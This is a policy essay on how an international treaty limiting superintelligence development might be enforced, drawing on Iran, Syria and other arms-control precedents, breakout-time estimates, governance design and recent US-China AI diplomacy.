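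In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

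The deal included a provision called snapback to get around the veto. Any country in the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not protect Iran by voting no.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not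 block the sanctions, but they called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise them.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They also ended inspections there, and as of November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The inspectors' only visits in the previous quarter were to an undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

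Nor can the agency say what happened to Iran's uranium. Its last estimate, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports, was 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began. Uranium-235 makes up 60% of this material, and the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for

440.9 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10 bombs

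if Iran could enrich it further. Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that blaming Iran for the loss of inspections reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media. The United States and its European allies reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents it. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes.

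The 2015 deal set Iran's programme back in a way that inspectors could measure. The bombing probably set it back too, but nobody outside Iran can tell by how much while inspectors are kept out.

### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a disarmament plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and within a year it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a report from the treaty's inspectors, confirms that other countries destroyed the chemicals and that all 27 declared production sites are gone.

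But Syria had kept some of its weapons and went on using gas. The Security Council had agreed in 2013 to impose sanctions or other compulsory measures if Syria did not comply (Arms Control Today, *UN Extends Syria CW Investigation*). Imposing them required a new vote, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions on 28 February 2017 (The World, 2017). Five weeks later an attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase (BBC News, *Syria*). UN investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. The nerve agent came from stocks that Syria had promised to destroy, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Russia rejected the findings, and its vetoes ended the inquiry that November (Arms Control Association, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

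The members of the chemical weapons treaty then went around the Security Council. In June 2018 they created their own team to identify attackers, which they could do by a two-thirds vote because no member has a veto. After the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, the treaty's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria met none of the council's demands. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. They had never punished a member this way, but the suspension did not make the Syrian government open its secret sites.

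Inspectors got into those sites only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The OPCW now suspects more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and in May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The treaty's council restored Syria's vote in July, Newsday reports. By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first destroyed since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

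Even so, the 2013 agreement removed most of a large arsenal in the middle of a civil war. But a state that gave up 90% of its AI chips might still be able to build a superintelligence with the rest.

### Twenty-nine days

Governments had years to respond to North Korea, Iran and Syria. They might have only weeks to respond to a forbidden training run. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Together they perform

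100,000 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If a run of that size were enough to produce the forbidden model, 29 days would be the state's breakout time.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A state accused under MIRI's draft has to explain itself | 5 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents complete 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| UN sanctions snap back after a complaint about Iran | 30 days |
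| A state's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 3 months |
| From the IAEA's finding against Iran to the first UN sanctions | 15 months |
| From North Korea's withdrawal to the first UN sanctions | 45 months |

A state that gave three months' notice and began training the same day could finish three such runs before it had legally left the treaty. In practice each would take longer than 29 days, because developers also run experiments beforehand and do more training afterwards. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and xAI has already used about five times as much as one of these runs for Grok 4. But other states might not notice a run on its first day. They would have hardly any time to respond under a much lower limit, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, which the same chips would pass in seven hours.

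Sanctions can take years to hurt an economy, so they cannot stop a training run that lasts a month. They can still deter one if the state is sure they will be imposed, which is the main argument for making them automatic. The parties would agree on the penalties in advance, and the penalties would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop them. The "snapback" mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran worked roughly like this, but it took slightly longer than the training run would, and Russia and China ignored the restored sanctions.

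Automatic penalties also need a trigger that nobody can dispute for long. Whether a state has turned inspectors away, cut a seal or moved registered chips would be a much better trigger than whether a model is dangerous.

### Fewer chips, or shared control of them

The other way to gain time is to slow breakout by capping the number of chips a state has. Breakout time is inversely proportional to that number, so a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 8,000 would need a year. Without effective restrictions on research, the cap would have to fall every year, because a threefold gain in efficiency would cut the 12 months to four.

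A cap like this would mean giving up nearly all of today's AI chips. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 41 hours if they could all work together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they accept that breakout times will be shorter as a result.

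States could instead keep their chips but share control of them. The draft mentions three possibilities:

- The United States and China could put switches in each other's data centres and use them to shut the chips down permanently.
- New chips could contain locks that stop them from working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.
- Countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

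The renewal period for licences has to be much shorter than the breakout time. If licences lasted a week, a state that broke away just after a renewal could complete about a quarter of the 29-day run before its chips stopped, and if they lasted a month, it could finish. A state with the chips on its own territory could also try to remove the locks or switches, and it would have plenty of time to prepare. Keeping the chips in data centres abroad avoids this problem, but few governments would want to depend on another country for computers that run their banks or help their armed forces. A government that controlled a switch might also be tempted to use it in an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker could use it to shut down much of a country's AI.

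MIRI's main text includes none of these. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This rule is sensible for a government that leaves openly and cooperates. If the government refused to hand over the chips, the other states would again have about a month to respond.

### From questions to air strikes

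The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a faster sequence than existing treaties have:

1. A party raises a concern. The accused state has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
2. If the explanation is not good enough, the governing council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused has to open the site within 24 hours.
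3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. Parties restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

The draft calls sabotage, seizure and military attack "Protective Actions". Any party could take them without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence. The target could be a party, a state that had left or one that had never joined. In an emergency, a party could act without imposing sanctions first.

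These attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise misuse.

Arms-control treaties usually don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they think a clear threat deters better and is easier to limit. They cite several precedents, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. These precedents show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that such attacks are legal or have lasting effects. Iran replaced the centrifuges. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the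 1998 bombing and could not return for nearly four years. Inspectors have since similarly lost access in Iran.

### Would rivals sabotage each other anyway?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would stop each other from building superintelligence even without a treaty. A great power would see a rival's attempt as a threat to its survival, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other state. States would therefore disable any project that came too close. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

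Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model, and go as far as destroying data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage alone might be enough, because governments would hold back their own projects to avoid provoking an attack. For this to be stable, each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours this kind of deterrence over a race, since it would slow both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

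The historical record is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. In all three cases the attackers were already at war with the target or much stronger than it. Great powers have been far more cautious with each other. Until 1949 the United States alone had the bomb, but it did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme. It considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided not to. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a rival's superintelligence would be a much greater threat than a rival's first bomb. That may be true, but a government would have to believe it strongly enough to risk a war before the superintelligence existed.

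A treaty would make sabotage easier to rely on. Inspectors would let each side see enough of the other's projects for deterrence to work, and each government would know from the agreed limit what it had to avoid. Without such a limit, a state might attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake, or wait too long because it could not tell how far along its rival was.

### War, false alarms and the strongest states

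An attack on a data centre could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. The draft has the parties promise not to treat Protective Actions as provocations, but a government under attack might break that promise, and a non-party would not have made it. When the United States bombed Iran in 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a nuclear-armed state could do far worse. Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort and that superintelligence is the greater danger. Whether a strike is worth a substantial risk of war depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, so people who disagree about that likelihood would disagree about many strikes even if they had the same evidence.

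The evidence could also be wrong, as it was when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that it no longer had. Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that a state cheats in one month out of every thousand, and that the system catches 90% of violations but wrongly accuses an honest state in 1% of months. The chance that an accusation is correct is

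(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

If a separate, equally reliable inspection with independent errors also finds a violation, the chance rises to about 89%. An accusation should therefore automatically trigger an inspection, and perhaps a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips, which does little harm if the accusation is false. It should not automatically trigger an attack. The draft requires credible evidence and a review by the council, but the review comes after the attack.

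The United States and China would be the hardest violators to punish, because either could veto UN sanctions and both are too powerful to attack safely. Under MIRI's draft, every member of the council has to agree to a challenge inspection. The United States and China would be its first two members, so each could also block an inspection of itself. When the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, the other parties objected but could not impose any serious penalty.

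Supporters of MAIM answer that a state does not need anyone's vote to sabotage a rival. The United States and China could also threaten to resume their own development if the other cheated. Many arms-control treaties rely on this kind of threat, but resuming a race that could kill both sides is a poor penalty, and a government that believed in the danger would find it hard to threaten convincingly. Mutual shutdown switches would be more credible because using one would not mean starting a war or resuming the race. They would have to be in place before anyone cheated, while both governments still wanted the agreement to work.

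## Who would run the body?

Whoever can block an inspection can protect a violator, so it matters who sits on the governing council. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China. By comparison, the IAEA's board has 35 countries. Some researchers expect several separate institutions with no central council.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | IAEA | Looser set of institutions |
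|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The United States, China and any states they add | A board of 35, and a conference of all members | Each institution's own members |
| Who has a veto | Every council member | Nobody | Depends on the institution |
| Who changes the limits | Technical staff, subject to veto | The board, but states must accept new inspection duties | Each institution or government |
| Who pays | Council members | All members | Each institution's members |
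| Who employs the inspectors | Mainly the American and Chinese governments | The agency | Mostly national governments |
| When it takes effect | Not settled | After 18 ratifications, including three of five named states | As each institution is ready |

### Votes and vetoes

In the draft, the two-member Executive Council approves challenge inspections, sets the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff do the daily work. The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision by the staff. It may invite other countries to its discussions, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues chose such a small council because no agreement could work without both countries, and because an agreement is easier to change when few states have to consent. But a quarrel between the two members over Taiwan or tariffs could paralyse the whole system.

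The IAEA decides most questions by majority. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 seats on the agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear capabilities, and the conference elects the other 22 members for two years. When the board found Iran in breach in June 2025, Russia and China voted against and lost 19 to 3. Great powers can tolerate this system partly because the agency's inspectors have few rights on their territory.

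*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies similar rules to AI. Five of the 15 council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all parties would elect the other ten. No member would have a veto, so eight members could vote to send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. The two countries could not block inspections of themselves, but they would be much less likely to join. A compromise might be to let each council member order a few inspections a year without a vote. Scher and colleagues already cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

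Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect overlapping institutions to divide the work of studying AI, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting security. Governments could start some of these institutions without a treaty and choose different members for each. No country could control the whole system by capturing one institution. But Klein and Patrick accept that such arrangements leave gaps, and that a government unhappy with one institution can turn to another or found its own. These weaknesses may be tolerable in a system for research or technical standards, but they are much more serious in one that has to stop every dangerous training run, because a violator could exploit any gap.

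### Changing the limits

The technical staff could tighten a training limit in an emergency, but after 30 days a single council member could restore the looser one. A deadlocked council would therefore be left with the looser limit, which would grow weaker each year as training became more efficient. The parties could reverse this by agreeing at the start on a schedule of yearly cuts, which would go ahead unless the whole council voted to stop them.

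The Montreal Protocol offers a way to tighten limits without giving any one country a veto. Two-thirds of the parties can vote to cut the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, if they include a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The cut then binds every party without new ratifications. In practice the parties have reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one country to hold out.

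The United States and China could very easily rewrite the agreement, because their council could amend it by consensus. Other parties could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

The IAEA's statute is very hard to amend. Two-thirds of the conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then formally accept it. Members approved a larger board in 1999, but the change has still not taken effect. A body for AI could not wait that long. It could require wide agreement for changes to its powers and use a faster procedure for technical limits.

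### Money and inspectors

Under the draft, the council's members would pay for everything, so either the United States or China could cripple the body by withholding its share. The IAEA charges all its members, on a scale based on the UN's. A member loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, but this gives the agency little protection if the United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget, withholds its share.

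The body would cost little by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, which would have bought about 15,000 H100s in 2025. Governments could afford to pay several years' contributions in advance, so that a country angry about one inspection could not quickly stop the next by withholding its contribution.

IAEA inspectors work for the agency and may not take instructions from any government. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs and would have to be at the site, wherever in the world it was. Washington and Beijing would probably trust their own officials more than an international staff, but every other country would have to admit American and Chinese officials to its laboratories.

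An inspection body that relies on experts and equipment lent by governments can be used for spying. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, depended heavily on such loans, and in 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used its work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq. The scandal helped to end the commission. Its successor employed inspectors directly as UN staff.

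### When would the treaty take effect?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how badly a rule on entry into force can go wrong. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains that the treaty can take effect only after all 44 listed states ratify it. The listed states had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. They included India, which had already announced that it would not sign.

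Thirty years later, nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required have still not ratified the treaty. Tonga ratified it in the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but this brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

Even willing states make such a rule risky. Suppose that each of 44 governments has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

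0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%

If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%. Real governments do not decide independently. Pakistan, for instance, is unlikely to ratify before India. But a long list of required states gives each one a veto, including those that least want the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect. It reached that number in October 1996 without the United States or Russia. The US Senate then approved it five days before it took effect, partly because American companies would otherwise have faced trade restrictions and the United States would have had no say in setting up the inspections. The low threshold put pressure on a reluctant United States, which could have kept the treaty from taking effect if it had been on a list of countries required to ratify.

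An AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, so it should probably require ratification by those two and only a modest number of others. The IAEA's founders used a similar formula, requiring 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Their statute took effect nine months after it opened for signature (United Nations, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957).

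Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a treaty could not sensibly require Taiwan to ratify it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### Could it be ready in time?

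President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Its first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it the job of inspecting most of the world's civilian nuclear programmes, but its stronger powers to look for undeclared work came only in 1997. That pace, which *International AI Institutions* recounts, would be far too slow for AI. If training became three times more efficient each year, even the four years from 1957 to 1961 would be enough for the computation behind a given capability to fall by a factor of

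3⁴ = 81

Much of the delay came from governments, which had to negotiate each new power. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, an IAEA committee took only about nine months to write the model agreement for inspections under it. In Syria, the first team of chemical weapons inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, less than three weeks after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of that month, Syria had disabled the equipment at its declared production sites. An existing organisation can start quickly when it already has the legal authority and trained staff.

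No existing organisation has both the legal authority and the expertise to inspect AI. The IAEA's statute covers atomic energy, so giving it AI data centres to inspect would require an amendment, and one adopted in 1999 has still not taken effect. Its inspectors would also need to learn a new field. A new body could instead hire experienced inspectors and copy the IAEA's procedures for seals, cameras and confidential information.

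The most encouraging example of a new body comes from Brazil and Argentina, two rivals that had both run secret nuclear programmes. They agreed on 18 July 1991 to create a joint inspection agency, ABACC, and the agreement took effect that December. According to its own timeline, ABACC had opened its headquarters and carried out its first inspections by the end of 1992. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. Two commissioners from each country supervise the agency, so neither side can outvote the other.

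ABACC is the closest precedent for a council of two rivals. Dunlap points out in *ABACC to the future* that it is the only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. But the speed with which it was set up is a little misleading, because Argentina and Brazil had already spent years building trust, and their presidents had visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Neither country had nuclear weapons to give up. The United States and China would start with less trust and much more to lose.

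For that reason, Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the agreement in stages:

1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips at home and researching ways to verify limits.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
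3. They negotiate limits and test the inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.

Each of the early stages would be useful even if the next one never came. But none of them has a deadline, and the two governments could exchange reports for years while they both kept training larger models. The fourth stage might also begin suddenly, after an accident or an attack, so a small joint staff with trained inspectors should be in place before then.

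Treaties often have a preparatory commission to do this kind of work. The IAEA's commission began on the day the agency's statute opened for signature, prepared the first budget and chose some of the first board members. The nuclear test-ban treaty has had a provisional secretariat since soon after it opened for signature. The secretariat runs the treaty's worldwide sensors and, according to a declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports efforts to persuade more states to ratify. A preparatory body can save time but cannot replace a treaty in force. The test-ban secretariat still cannot carry out inspections because its treaty is not yet in force.

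Once the agreement took effect, the staff could begin with the largest chip clusters. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 1,000 by the tenth day and those with 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters would have until the second year. Each deadline is roughly how long a cluster of that size would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. Since a few large facilities hold the great majority of AI chips, most of the world's AI computing power would be registered almost immediately.

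### Would the body itself be dangerous?

A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also abuse its power. *International AI Institutions* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who thinks central control over frontier models would benefit already powerful laboratories and anyone willing to steal from them. He expects the results to be deeply illiberal.

The draft would protect today's leading companies to some extent. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not legally train anything as large. But the leading companies could not train the better models they are counting on, and anyone can already download many of the older ones.

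Howard's worry about theft applies most directly to plans like MAGIC, under which a single laboratory would have the best models. But the draft by Scher and colleagues creates a similar problem with research. Governments would have to report accidental discoveries of forbidden methods to the technical body, which would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. The two countries with the most computing power would get other countries' most dangerous ideas, and could use them if the agreement collapsed. It would be safer to tell the two countries only that someone had made a discovery and how much computation it might save.

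The body would also need to monitor people. The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work and station auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, but around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and about a million work for the most important hardware companies. The number under surveillance could therefore grow greatly if the first rules failed. A government could also use the treaty as a pretext for monitoring a scientist it considered troublesome.

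Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained development would concentrate power far more than an international agency would. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain an economic and military advantage that nobody could reverse. Governments can at least replace an agency's head, cut its budget or withdraw from it.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon. It is weaker against Howard, who wants many people rather than one company to have powerful AI. Scher and colleagues argue that wide access would be dangerous too, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders could keep up with attackers if everyone had the same models. If they could, the surveillance would be hard to justify.

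### Checks on its power

A narrow mandate is the simplest check. The draft exempts small training runs and small chip clusters, and it bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. It also requires a record of who has looked at a developer's data.

Appeals are less developed. The draft's article on training lets an American or Chinese inspector refuse a run, but gives the developer no way to challenge the decision. Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline any number of times. Governments may appeal against excessive delays. *International AI Institutions* describes a plan by Gutierrez that goes further, with an arbitration board that would hear complaints from AI developers as well as states. A board like this would need to decide quickly, and the run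 would have to wait until it did.

Publication would help outsiders notice abuse. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, details of model tests would stay secret unless the head of the technical body thought that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Secrecy is sensible for a recipe for a weapon, but the body could publish statistics on how many runs the inspectors had refused, in which countries and why, without revealing anything dangerous.

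A sunset clause would end the body's powers on a fixed date unless the parties renewed them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years. When the parties met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, the states without nuclear weapons used the decision to obtain new promises, including a test-ban treaty by the end of 1996. The draft for AI would last indefinitely. Setting an expiry date for its training limits would be risky, because each side would know when to be ready to race. The powers to monitor researchers could expire with less risk, and governments would have to show that they still needed them.

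### Countries that did not write the rules

Nearly all countries lack a frontier AI company. Under the draft, these countries would have to accept the limits and inspections or lose access to AI chips, and they would have no vote either way.

Poorer countries already complain that others are making the rules for AI. *International AI Institutions* cites research by Veale and others, who find that initiatives often invite these countries to take part without giving them the resources to do so meaningfully. Klein and Patrick add that policy discussions in the Global South have focused more on how AI could help development, while the best-known international efforts have focused on its dangers. A treaty written by the United States and China would probably deepen the resentment.

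The arrangement is defensible because the limits would burden the United States and China far more than countries with no frontier companies, which would also gain protection from a danger they cannot control themselves. Scher and colleagues propose offering member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the other countries would have no way to stop the council from loosening the limits for its own benefit, or from ignoring violations that both council members wanted to hide.

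Two neighbours who inspect only each other could agree to cheat together, so Brazil and Argentina had to reassure outsiders. They signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that, according to NTI, gave the IAEA its own responsibilities in both countries. An AI treaty could likewise send inspectors from third countries to American and Chinese data centres.

It could also let the council tighten limits quickly by itself but require the consent of most other parties to loosen them. That would give the rest of the world some power without slowing the response to an emergency. A simple majority would be enough, and requiring three-quarters, as the whaling commission does, could make the limits almost impossible to lift.

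## Would the United States, China and other states agree?

An enforcement body would achieve little without the United States and China, and neither has offered to limit its own AI development. A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger both countries, but each worries that the other will build one first and keep control of it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks this rivalry makes it very hard for the two countries to take aggressive action together, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

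### When would a government choose restraint?

The choice depends on what each government believes, which is easiest to see in a simple game. Suppose that two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or to race to build a superintelligence. Winning the race is worth 30 points, losing it costs 30, and a catastrophe costs each country 100. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Every project that races has a separate chance, *d*, of causing the catastrophe. A government that races alone can therefore expect a score of

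30 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d*

The points are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. One government's expected scores are:

| What the two governments do | *d* = 10% | *d* = 25% | *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 17 | −2.5 | −22 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −37 | −47.5 | −58 |
| Both race | −19 | −44 | −64 |

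If the danger is 10%, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 17 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −19 instead of −37 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and score −19, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic recently warned of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. With these payoffs, two governments that believed this figure would still race.

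If the danger is 25%, a government wants to do whatever its rival does. Racing alone is now slightly worse than mutual restraint, but being left behind is still worse than joining the race. Suppose that a government thinks there is a probability *x* that its rival will race in secret. Holding back is the better choice if

47.5*x* < 2.5(1 − *x*) + 43.75*x*

which is true when *x* is below 40%. Two frightened governments could therefore still race because neither trusted the other.

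A government should race whatever its rival does if the danger is below about 23%, and match its rival if the danger is between about 23% and 30%. Above 30%, it should hold back even if its rival races. At 40%, for example, a second project would add more risk than it was worth.

These thresholds depend on how bad defeat would be. A government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would join a race at any level of danger. A country that is ahead also has more reason to race. If it expected to win four times out of five, at a danger of 25% it would hold back only if it thought the chance of cheating was below about 15%, instead of 40%.

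A treaty can introduce penalties and inspections. At a danger of 10%, a government gains 17 points by racing alone, so an expected penalty of more than 17 points would make it prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. Inspections would reduce the suspicion that the rival was cheating. But neither would show governments how dangerous superintelligence is, and persuading only one government of the danger would not be enough. If China thought the danger was 40% and the United States thought it was 10%, China would hold back and the United States would race.

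Real governments also have more options than the players in the game. They can slow down a little, see whether the other side does the same, and then slow down more. This makes small agreements more valuable than they look, if each side can check what the other has done.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). When asked which guardrails he meant, he said the standard ones. Just before the trip, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that neither country can easily call for restraint in AI-assisted cyberattacks while both are testing how well their best models can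 carry them out.

Expectations were low before the second summit, in Washington in September. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The summit still produced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which officials will exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's name is a little misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. According to the White House, Xi agreed to use it too.

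Both governments confirmed these arrangements, though China's short statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of this limits what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

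Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the partial test ban less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating it for years, and the hotline didn't produce it. An earlier American-Chinese dialogue on AI is a less encouraging precedent. It met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

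Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the new dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports his statement and says that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), BigGo Finance's second-hand account of the interview. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also reported Trump's statement the next day that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails.

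The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The only joint plan the report describes is for the relationship as a whole. This does not prove that Trump was wrong about the conversation, but inspectors cannot check compliance with a guardrail that only one side has announced and nobody has defined.

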